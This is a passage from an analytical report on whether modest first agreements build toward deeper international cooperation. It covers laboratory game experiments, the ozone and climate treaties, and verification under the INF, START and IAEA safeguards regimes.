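Two players who cooperated throughout would together earn 60 points, and two who never cooperated would earn 20. The table shows results for some of the splits.

| Share of stakes in second round | Players cooperating in first round | Players cooperating in second round | Average joint earnings in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
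| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Players earned most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. At the best of these splits they made about 35 per cent more than in the worst case, where all the stakes fell in a single round, but only about 5 per cent more than with an even split. Starting very small helped little. When the first round carried a tenth of the stakes, almost four in five players cooperated in it, but nearly everyone defected in the second round, which carried the rest.

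First-round cooperation was also a weak predictor of second-round cooperation. Among games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round of 232, and both cooperated again in only 26 of those (11 per cent). After any other first round, both players cooperated in the second about 5 per cent of the time, mostly in games where very little was at stake in that round. An observer who saw only the first rounds would have badly overestimated how often these players would cooperate when more was at stake, which is the error the selection objection is about.

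The players in this experiment did not choose the split, whereas governments decide how ambitious a first agreement should be. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson therefore repeated the game with 66 new players in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (2018). Each player proposed a split, and the computer picked one of the two proposals at random. The most profitable split again put 60 per cent in the second round, and players moved towards it with experience. In the 20-game sessions, the share of players who usually put more in the second round than in the first rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six. In a 40-game session, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent.

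Players also did better with a moderate split when one of them had proposed it. In the last ten games of the 20-game sessions, pairs in which one player had proposed a split between 40 and 60 per cent earned about 19 per cent more than pairs given the same splits by the computer. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that a sensible proposal signals good character, but acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the kind of player who proposes such splits. The same selection problem arises with governments, since one that offers a well-judged first step may be one that would have cooperated anyway.

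### Adding members and raising targets slowly

Another way to start small is to begin with few members. Researchers have studied this with a game in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and the lowest choice in the group limits what everyone earns. If all choose 7, each earns $0.90. A player who chooses 7 loses $0.30 if someone else chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 guarantees a gain of $0.30. Nobody gains by cheating, but a player who isn't sure what the others will do has good reason to play safe.

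Large groups find it much harder to coordinate than pairs do. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) compiles earlier studies in which 86 per cent of pairs had settled on the best outcome by the fifth round, while every group of eight or more had fallen to the worst.

Weber tried to grow large groups from small ones. In his five control sessions, 12 students played together from the start. In the growth sessions, two people began and others joined on a schedule everyone knew, until all 12 were playing. Some newcomers had seen the group's results in every earlier round, and the whole group knew they had. Others had waited in another room and knew nothing about those results.

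None of the groups that started with 12 members, and none of those with uninformed newcomers, kept the lowest effort above 1. Several groups with informed newcomers did, and some maintained the best outcome at full size. The early success helped only when later members knew about it and knew that the others did too. In arms control, a public record of inspections could provide this shared knowledge.

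Similar results hold in harder settings. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, used a game in which players pay into a common fund and are tempted to let others pay. A small cooperative group absorbed people from a less cooperative one, either one at a time or all at once. Slow entry led to more cooperation and higher earnings for both newcomers and original members. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave and merge groups as they liked. In most communities, small groups that had set a norm of full effort grew into large, efficient ones. Players who at first doubted the norm eventually followed it.

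These experiments increase the number of players, but the stepping-stone claim is about how much the players give up. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing it. According to the study's registration (Asher, Nikolov and Ye, 2015), the researchers randomly assigned groups to stakes that were high from the beginning, stakes that stayed low for a few rounds and then jumped to high, or stakes that rose gradually. Groups whose stakes rose gradually coordinated best once the stakes were high.

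The groups that faced a jump are the closest laboratory equivalent of banning a low-value technology and then a valuable one. They too had a few easy rounds to build confidence, but they did worse than groups whose contribution levels rose gradually. The researchers explain this difference through beliefs. A player who has seen the others contribute at one level has good reason to expect them to contribute at a slightly higher level, but much less reason to expect it at a far higher one. If so, states need several agreements of intermediate difficulty between a treaty on glass fragments and a treaty on something armies depend on.

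### What the laboratory leaves out

Each of these experiments used only one kind of game. Players who cooperated early faced the same choice again, with more at stake or in a larger group. The experiments therefore didn't test whether cooperation on one problem carries over to a different one, as it would have to if success in restraining one weapon were to help with another.

Laboratory players also risk very little money. Andreoni and Samuelson paid two cents a point in some sessions and six in others and found no significant difference in behaviour, but no player took home more than $24. The largest increase in stakes in their experiment was ninefold, from a tenth of the total to nine tenths, and it produced almost the lowest joint earnings. Moving from a ban on a useless weapon to limits on a decisive one could raise the stakes a thousandfold or more. The experiments provide no direct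 evidence about increases of that size, and their trend is discouraging.

Players also see exactly what their partners did. States and companies often don't, which makes good behaviour less convincing. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of trustworthy rivals and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones took a costly step. Suppose the rest all claim to have taken it too, and half of these false claims go undetected. Then 95 per cent of trustworthy rivals and 65 per cent of untrustworthy ones appear to have kept their word. Seeing a rival apparently comply now raises the estimated chance that it is trustworthy from 50 per cent to only 59, instead of 75. Better inspection would therefore make the same concession more persuasive by catching more of the cheating.

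Finally, the players in these games have equal power. In the game Yoder and Haynes used, two trustworthy players lose the same amount if a partner exploits them, and neither can force the other to accept terms. A superpower can give up a hundred missiles with little danger, so its concession is easy to dismiss. A small country that gave up the same number might have none left, which would make its concession far more convincing but perhaps suicidal. Yoder and Haynes point to later models in which states can still reassure each other while the balance of power is shifting, but their experiment did not test this.

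## Whether shallow agreements deepen: ozone and climate

Researchers decided when to raise the stakes in the experiments, but governments have to agree on every increase. In environmental policy, they often start by signing a framework convention, which sets a general aim, regular meetings and voting rules but limits little or nothing. Later they add protocols with precise obligations. They used this method for the ozone layer from 1985 and for the climate from 1992, with very different results.

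### Why negotiators start with a framework

Governments may not yet agree that there is a problem. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, give the example of a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. Its signatories disagreed about how serious acid rain was, so they promised only monitoring and research. The findings helped persuade them to adopt protocols on individual pollutants.

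A weak start also lets governments try out a rule. Exporters of pesticides and industrial chemicals first followed a voluntary procedure for obtaining the importing country's consent, which governments made binding in 1998. Governments that meet regularly can add powers that the original treaty lacked. In 1979 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species set up a standing committee, which later began recommending that members suspend trade with persistent violators, although nothing in the treaty specifically provides for this.

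Trust also takes time to develop. The European Court of Human Rights found its first violation 18 years after governments adopted the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950, and by 1970 it had issued only nine judgments. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. Bodansky and Diringer think governments accepted the court's authority as they watched it decide cases.

Most of these examples are successes, so they show that weak treaties can deepen but not how often they do. Bodansky and Diringer acknowledge that treaties can stall or weaken, and that much depends on whether governments become more willing to act.

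Legal scholars have proposed the same method for new technologies. In *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester (2011) wanted governments to negotiate a framework convention as soon as possible for engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Lynn Bergeson saw the appeal but doubted that the time was right for the work officials would have to put into even a treaty that sets no limits.

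### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and as solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and share information, and planned further talks on a protocol. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

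The later steps also covered halons, which put out fires, and methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil. Eventually they covered two groups of chemicals that had replaced CFCs. HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do, while HFCs do almost no damage to ozone but trap a great deal of heat. The table gives the main obligations for industrial countries.

| Step | Main obligations | Substitutes at the time |
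|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Research and exchange of information | On sale for spray cans, but not for most refrigeration |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Freeze CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998; freeze halons from 1992 | Under development for refrigeration |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 | First HFC factories opening |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; end HCFCs by 2030; freeze methyl bromide from 1995 | On sale for most CFC uses, but not for all uses of methyl bromide |
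| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 | Refrigerants that trap less heat on sale for many uses |

The Montreal Protocol made its limits unusually easy to tighten. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a large majority can vote to speed up cuts in a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the decision binds every party without a new ratification. Only new chemicals require an amendment that each country must ratify. In 1990 and 1992 governments used the faster procedure to phase out CFCs sooner and the slower one to add other chemicals.

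The protocol also made staying out costly. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later stopped selling to them. Members also restricted imports of non-members' products that contained the chemicals, so a country that refused to join risked losing export markets for its refrigerators and air conditioners.

Poorer countries received ten extra years to make the first cuts, but China and India still stayed out because they expected the substitutes to be expensive. In London, governments created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching, with up to $240 million for the first three years if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

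### Whether the first cuts followed what firms already planned

A sceptic can argue that the 1987 cuts placed little burden on the main producers. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and European countries that still used them could make much of the required cut by reducing that use. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs. Downs adds that big American chemical firms had responded to evidence of the danger by developing substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for the treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with what governments would have done voluntarily.

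This argument explains the halving of CFCs better than their elimination. Substitutes for the CFCs used in refrigeration were not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont had said a year earlier that it could produce them in about five years if regulation created a market, since customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were cheap. In early March 1988, its chairman refused a request from US senators to stop making CFCs. The company reversed its position later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica.

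The largest producer had therefore decided to leave the business before governments met in London, and the agreement partly followed its plans. But the 1987 protocol had helped shape those plans by guaranteeing that demand for substitutes would grow. New science also influenced them, and we can't separate the two effects precisely.

The Copenhagen changes are harder for the sceptic to explain because they set an end date for HCFCs, in which producers had only recently invested. But the date was almost 40 years away, so firms had time to recover their investment. When governments later agreed to end most uses of methyl bromide by 2005, American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate replacement. The United States obtained exemptions for more than a decade.

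The Kigali Amendment followed the earlier pattern, in that large American chemical firms supported limits on HFCs and several of them had newer refrigerants to sell. Still, the existing ozone treaty made the agreement easier to reach. The climate treaties also covered HFCs, but negotiators chose to cut them through the ozone treaty, which already had expert panels, a working fund and a record of regulating the same industry. This is good evidence of carry-over, because negotiators used institutions built for one environmental problem to address another.

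The first binding cuts probably made later ones cheaper by creating a market for substitutes. The Vienna Convention could not have done this alone, because it gave firms no reason to invest in substitutes. Governments moved more slowly where a substitute was missing or poor, as with methyl bromide.

By 2026 every UN member state belonged to the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and more than 160 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. Countries have almost entirely stopped producing the original chemicals for uses the protocol controls. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

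### The same method in climate policy

Climate negotiators copied the ozone treaties. In the framework convention of 1992, industrial countries agreed only to aim to return their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave them binding targets, which averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. The American target was 7 per cent below. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

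In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two protocols' estimated costs and benefits for the United States. For Montreal, he used government estimates of $21 billion in costs and $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits to the United States would have been $1,373 billion. For Kyoto, he used economists' estimates of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits.

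On these figures, the United States gained about $170 for every dollar it spent on the Montreal Protocol, but would have gained less than four cents for every dollar spent on Kyoto. Cutting CFCs cost the United States so little compared with the benefit that it had good reason to do it even alone. An agreement was still valuable, because other countries' cuts added about $2,200 billion to the American benefit.

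The comparison exaggerates the contrast in two ways. The Montreal estimate counts benefits up to 2165, including lives saved among people not yet born, and would be far smaller if it gave less weight to the distant future. The Kyoto estimate covers only the targets in that protocol, which supporters valued mainly as a start. If Kyoto had made deeper cuts more likely later, part of their value should count as a benefit of Kyoto. But correcting for both would probably not reverse the ranking, because fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, while CFCs were a minor product with replacements on the way.

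The United States never ratified Kyoto, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada withdrew a decade later, while Japan and Russia refused new targets for the years after 2012. The protocol had no trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding successor and produced a political accord instead. Bodansky and Diringer note that the conference never formally adopted it.

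Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. Thompson, in *Rational Design in Motion*, calls flexibility the most important feature of the climate regime and examines whether uncertainty produced it. Flexibility helped bring nearly every country into the agreement, but it also lets a government promise only what it already intends to do.

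The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered the country to leave the 1992 convention as well, which the Senate had approved without serious opposition when it seemed to require little. The other large emitters remain in the Paris Agreement. According to the UN Environment Programme, global emissions reached a record in 2024, about 50% higher than in 1990. In late 2025 the programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries met all their targets.

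These projections are lower than those made before Paris, partly because clean energy has become much cheaper. The cost of solar power fell by more than 80 per cent in the 2010s, mainly because of national subsidies and large-scale manufacturing in China. International targets may have encouraged some of those policies, but no protocol created a market for solar panels as the Montreal Protocol did for CFC substitutes.

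Bodansky and Diringer recommended small steps after the Copenhagen climate talks failed because they saw no faster route that governments would accept. They did not claim that gradual progress was the best approach, and they warned that it might be too slow to prevent catastrophic warming.

### Testing the transformational model

The transformationalists expect discussion among members of a weak treaty to lead to stricter rules. Downs examined their model of treaty design again in a 2000 article with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom. Its advocates recommend admitting almost every state and starting with soft commitments that have few or no targets or deadlines. They also want members to make decisions nearly unanimously and handle lapses through discussion, because they expect punishment to discourage states from joining and sharing information.

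Downs pointed out that decades of negotiation between the two Koreas, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, had changed little. Governments also learn about environmental damage from the press and campaign groups, not only through a treaty. By contrast, governments around the north-east Atlantic found it much easier to ban oil-based drilling fluids once companies had developed water-based ones.

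To test the model, Downs and his co-authors started with 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. They found 14 that had followed all the transformational recommendations and compared these with seven "sequential" agreements, which had begun with fewer members and much stronger enforcement and then admitted others. On their scale, the median sequential agreement had produced 53 per cent more change in behaviour. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained after they allowed for the number of members.

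Membership of the sequential agreements rose by an average of 308 per cent despite their strong enforcement, which suggests that states will join demanding agreements they had no part in designing.

The test has serious weaknesses. It covered only seven agreements, and Downs himself called the scale crude. The scale measured how far behaviour had changed since each treaty was signed, so it included changes that would have happened without the treaty. Governments may also choose soft treaties for the hardest problems. Mitchell, in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that researchers comparing treaties need to account for the kind of problem each one addresses. A soft climate treaty might achieve less than a strict treaty on a single chemical even if both were perfectly designed.

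The ozone treaties fit the model only at the beginning. The Vienna Convention was soft and open to all, but two and a half years later governments added fixed targets, majority voting and trade restrictions, all of which are contrary to the model. Climate negotiators followed the model more closely, with near-universal membership and decisions by consensus, and returned to it in Paris after Kyoto's binding targets had failed to hold major emitters. This contrast is evidence against the model, but the difference in costs could explain much of the contrast.

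### Whether to start with few members or many

If deliberation rarely changes what reluctant governments want, committed governments might do better to start without them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) made a formal argument for this in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) explains their reasoning with eleven states that each want a different limit on pollution. Members choose a single limit by simple majority, and all of them must follow it. If all eleven states join, they will choose the limit that the sixth-strictest prefers. If only the five strictest join, they will choose the limit that the third-strictest prefers, which is much lower. They can admit the other states later, once those states want stricter rules.

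Downs saw this pattern in European integration. France and Germany went ahead in the 1950s without Britain, which would have accepted only a weaker arrangement. Waiting for discussion to change British minds might have delayed integration for years.

Gilligan replied that the case for starting small depends on every member having the same limit. Many treaties let members accept different limits, so a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' limits. He tested this with a model in which one state proposes a separate limit for each member, and the others accept if they would do at least as well as they would by continuing to negotiate. In his main example, without a treaty, four states would each emit one unit of pollution and a fifth would emit two. The table shows emissions with and without the fifth state.

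| | No treaty | Treaty among four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State proposing the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of three other states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Admitting the heavy polluter leads the three ordinary members to cut their pollution more. The heavy polluter's cuts make the treaty more valuable to them, so the proposing state can ask them for deeper cuts without driving them away. The proposing state relaxes its own limit slightly, but total pollution is still more than a third lower than under the smaller treaty.

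Gilligan cites the Montreal Protocol as a real example. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of world CFC consumption. Members did not all have to reach the same level. The extra time for poorer countries supports his argument, because it meant governments could bring in China and India without slowing the cuts in richer countries.

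Gilligan's model leaves out free riding, which proved important for Kyoto. The heavy polluter would be better off outside the treaty, enjoying the other states' cuts without making any. It joins only because he assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty and sends everyone back to negotiate. In reality the other parties can go ahead without it, as they did when the United States rejected Kyoto. The Montreal Protocol discouraged free riding with trade restrictions that made it expensive to stay out.

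In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) also consider the supposed choice between depth and wide membership too simple, because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are and how closely members are monitored. A treaty could therefore be strict in one respect and lenient in another, with different effects on who joins.

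Even Downs recommended starting with a few members only when they would gain something worthwhile without the absent states. He thought the landmine treaty met this condition because many of the countries ready to sign had mines in their own soil. But he thought a ban on anti-missile research would achieve almost nothing if only developing countries signed it, because the countries able to do such research could continue.

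## Whether inspection practice carries over

An easy agreement could also leave governments with inspectors who notice cheating sooner. In the tariff model, faster detection makes a deeper agreement possible. The benefit depends on which parts of an inspection system governments can reuse.

### The parts of a verification system

Verification usually starts with declarations. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They first exchanged lists of these missiles, their launchers and their bases. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, they updated the lists every six months and reported anything they destroyed within 48 hours. Lists make even short visits useful, because an inspector who finds one unlisted missile has shown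 that the list is incomplete.

Negotiators also need counting rules, which turn missiles and aircraft into the numbers that a treaty limits. The INF Treaty credited each type of missile with a fixed number of warheads, so inspectors did not have to look inside missiles to count them. Such rules can also make a treaty's cuts appear deeper than they are. Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, expected the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) to cut long-range nuclear forces by 10 to 20 per cent instead of the advertised 50, partly because of its counting rules. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

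Inspectors visit bases and factories to check the declarations. Satellites, X-ray machines and radiation detectors can do some of this checking without people, as seismometers do for nuclear tests. Finally, the parties need somewhere to take disputes. The American and Soviet governments used joint commissions in which neither side could outvote the other, so a commission could clarify a rule but couldn't find that either side had broken it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has a board that can vote to report a country to the UN Security Council.

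Governments can reuse some of these parts more easily than others. A declaration form, a procedure for escorting visitors and a Russian-speaking officer are as useful for one missile as for another. Counting rules and sensors are designed for a particular weapon and may be useless for the next. Willingness to admit foreigners is a choice rather than a skill, and a government can reverse it overnight.

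### How much an inspector may see

An officer who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, base a theory of arms control on this problem. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another monitors it. The monitoring state must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would gain more by using what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

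The first requirement resembles the condition for the tariff treaty. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. The programme costs k and brings a gain of G if it succeeds. S is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out discounting, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

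The cheater loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious, or if the other side catches it first.

Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If a weapons programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the watching state needs about an 11 per cent chance of detecting it. If a faster programme has a 20 per cent chance of success, the state needs about a 31 per cent chance of detecting it. Suppose also that inspections good enough to detect more than 25 per cent of programmes would expose too many military secrets. The two states could then ban the slower weapon but not the faster one. A less revealing method of inspection might raise that limit to 40 per cent, which would make a ban on the faster weapon possible too. Practice under an easy agreement could help with a harder one if it produced such a method.

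In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, if inspection exposed nothing except cheating. The selection objection would not lead one to expect this. The result depends on their assumption that the states can divide the savings from not arming in a way that suits both. But it suggests that whether states can give up a weapon depends on how easily others can see it and what secrets are kept near it, as well as on its value.

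Their history of the interwar years shows the difference. The naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors, since spies and journalists could watch a ship being built over several years. (Small excesses in tonnage escaped notice, including those of the Japanese and American ships that broke the Washington treaty.) Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know.

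### From Antarctica to missile bases

Governments first accepted broad inspection rights in Antarctica, where they had almost nothing to hide. They later allowed inspections at military exercises, at missile bases and inside the nose cones of working missiles.

| Agreement | What foreign inspectors could visit | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Any station, equipment, or ship or aircraft that was loading or unloading | At any time, without limit |
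| Stockholm accord, 1986 | Large military exercises in Europe, in teams of four | One challenge a year for each state against the other alliance |
| INF treaty, 1987 | Missile bases, depots and former factories, in teams of ten; one factory gate on each side, with up to 30 resident inspectors | More than 340 visits allowed in the first year |
| START I, 1991 | Bases for long-range missiles, bombers and missile submarines; factory gates | 28 routine visits a year, after a first round to check the lists |
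| New START, 2010 | Similar bases, but no resident inspectors at factories | 18 visits a year |

The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and requires members to declare their expeditions, stations and any military personnel in advance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, American teams carried out inspections in seven years between 1971 and 1989 and visited Soviet stations every time. The inspections were small; in 1980, five people inspected six stations belonging to five countries.

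There is little evidence for a Kobe University white paper's claim that the Antarctic inspections paved the way for those under the INF treaty. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) finds that American negotiators first thought of Antarctica as an isolated case. Some soon saw uses for the model elsewhere, but later initiatives took only broad inspiration from it. The Soviet Union received American inspectors in Antarctica for at least 15 years while refusing to admit them to military sites at home, so experience of harmless inspections did not by itself make it willing to accept riskier ones.

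The Stockholm accord came much closer to military secrets. Its 35 members had to announce large exercises 42 days ahead and invite observers to those with more than 17,000 troops. They could also demand an inspection, and the host had no right to refuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had never before given foreigners an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside Soviet territory.

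But the accord gave inspectors little practice before the INF treaty took effect. The official history of the American inspection agency, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *A New Treaty, a New Agency*, records only five challenge inspections in 1987, one of them by the United States.

The United States set up that agency, the On-Site Inspection Agency, in January 1988. Its first staff of about 40 included former attachés in Moscow, Russian linguists, INF negotiators and officers from the missile units that the treaty would abolish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history. The first director, Roland Lajoie, had led the US Military Liaison Mission, a small unit allowed to travel in East Germany, where it gathered intelligence on Soviet forces. A former inspector recalled in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart* that many of the mission's other members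 also joined the agency. The most relevant experience therefore came from authorized intelligence gathering, not from earlier agreements to give something up.

The inspectors worked out many of their methods during the first visits. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* describes how the first phase set precedents for later INF inspections. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, recalled leading a team to the Kapustin Yar test range to watch the first Soviet missile destroyed under the treaty. By December 1989, after 18 months of inspections, the two governments had learned enough to sign a further agreement on verification procedures. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

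Evidence of carry-over is much stronger from the INF treaty to START I. The same American agency inspected under both. According to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, it grew from 40 to 250 people as it took on agreements signed in 1990 on nuclear tests, conventional forces and chemical weapons. American monitors were already living beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* notes that their mission later continued because of START. Inspectors also kept the INF routine of checking the initial weapons lists, arriving at short notice and travelling with an escort from the host country.

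START I added a procedure that addressed Coe and Vaynman's problem. Inspectors could choose a missile and have its nose cone removed to count the warheads. The hosts could first cover the warheads, which hid their design but not their number.

Later negotiators built on this system but removed parts of it. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspections, so the two governments relied on those under START I, which remained in force until December 2009. New START allowed fewer visits than START I, but inspectors could check more on each one. Every missile and bomber carried its own identification number, and inspectors counted the warheads actually on a missile instead of using a number fixed for its type. But the American monitors had left Votkinsk when START I expired, and Russia did not let them return. Bunn had predicted in 1990 that START's declarations and inspections would provide "an excellent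 base for deeper reductions". New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads, compared with 6,000 under START I, although the different counting rules make the cut hard to measure.

### Practice or politics

The rival explanation is that a new leadership in Moscow opened the sites, and inspectors merely used the opportunity. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Soviet Union had rejected an American proposal for inspections at any time and place, but it accepted intrusive inspections in the second round, from 1985 to 1987.

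Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the Soviet change at Stockholm to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator at the conference, who overcame opposition from the armed forces and the KGB. Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience, gave negotiators more freedom than his predecessor had. Hotta doubts that the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, another possible explanation for the new openness, was decisive.

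The order of events is also evidence that Stockholm did not cause Soviet openness about missiles. A Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, offered on West Berlin television to destroy the European SS-20 missiles in front of international inspectors if NATO did the same. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported the offer in February, seven months before the Stockholm talks ended. Moscow was therefore willing to discuss missile inspections before it had tried inspections of military exercises.

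Stockholm may still have helped by making such offers believable, which would be carry-over through trust rather than skill. An interview commits a government to very little, but letting NATO officers into a military district carries a real risk, so in Kydd's terms a state that planned to cheat would be less likely to let them in. A Western diplomat made a similar point during the talks, telling the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet change could have "heavy implications" for other disarmament negotiations (*Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*).

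Coe and Vaynman give some credit to practical knowledge, but not to knowledge from earlier treaties. They report that American officials realized they could not accept their own first proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories with secrets about stealth aircraft and radar. The Americans then proposed resident inspectors at a single plant. They also designed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Soviet political leaders decided that the armed forces wanted secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass officers more than they would weaken the country.

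In her 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty between rivals. If she is right, the timing of the INF treaty depended more on events inside the Soviet Union than on how far inspection techniques had advanced.

Later Soviet and Russian behaviour also followed politics more closely than experience. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020) reviewed 35 years of American reports on whether Moscow kept its agreements. He found frequent violations in the early 1980s, improvement towards the end of the Cold War and new violations from the 2000s. In one case, the United States refused to conclude START until the Soviet Union dealt with a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke an earlier treaty on missile defence. Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and work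 to dismantle the radar began. Ford was a State Department official in the administration that had left the INF treaty a year before, so he had an interest in stressing Russian violations.

His review also shows that one government can treat two inspected agreements very differently. Russia began secretly developing a missile banned by the INF treaty, probably by the mid-2000s, and tested it from 2008, but it complied with START and then, by the American account, with New START. The difference might be because INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001 while inspections of long-range forces continued, although INF inspectors could visit only listed sites and might not have found the new missile even if their inspections had continued. Ford adds that Russia saw its security worsening and by 2004 openly wanted to end or change the INF treaty. Thirteen years of successful inspection did not stop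 the treaty from becoming a greater sacrifice for Russia.

Political change therefore explains why Moscow admitted inspectors in the 1980s better than accumulated practice does. Practice mattered afterwards, because without the INF agency and its tested procedures, inspections under START would probably have started more slowly and with more disputes. New START inspections also continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, despite worse relations.

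### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has inspected civilian nuclear sites for longer than any other international body. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The first rules, from 1961, covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat. They applied only where a government had put a particular reactor or delivery of fuel under inspection, often because the supplier insisted. By 1968 the agency's members had extended the rules to large reactors, fuel factories and plants that extract plutonium from used fuel.

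The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was far more demanding. It required countries without nuclear weapons to renounce them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article III requires these countries to negotiate agreements with the IAEA in accordance with "the Agency's safeguards system". The drafters wrote an existing inspectorate and its methods into the new treaty. No comparable document links Antarctica to the INF treaty.

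Under the new agreements, which followed a model from 1971, plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors check the accounts by measuring samples, attaching seals and reviewing film from cameras. They aim to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency sets this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and pressed for limits on access. During routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed points in plants that the government had declared.

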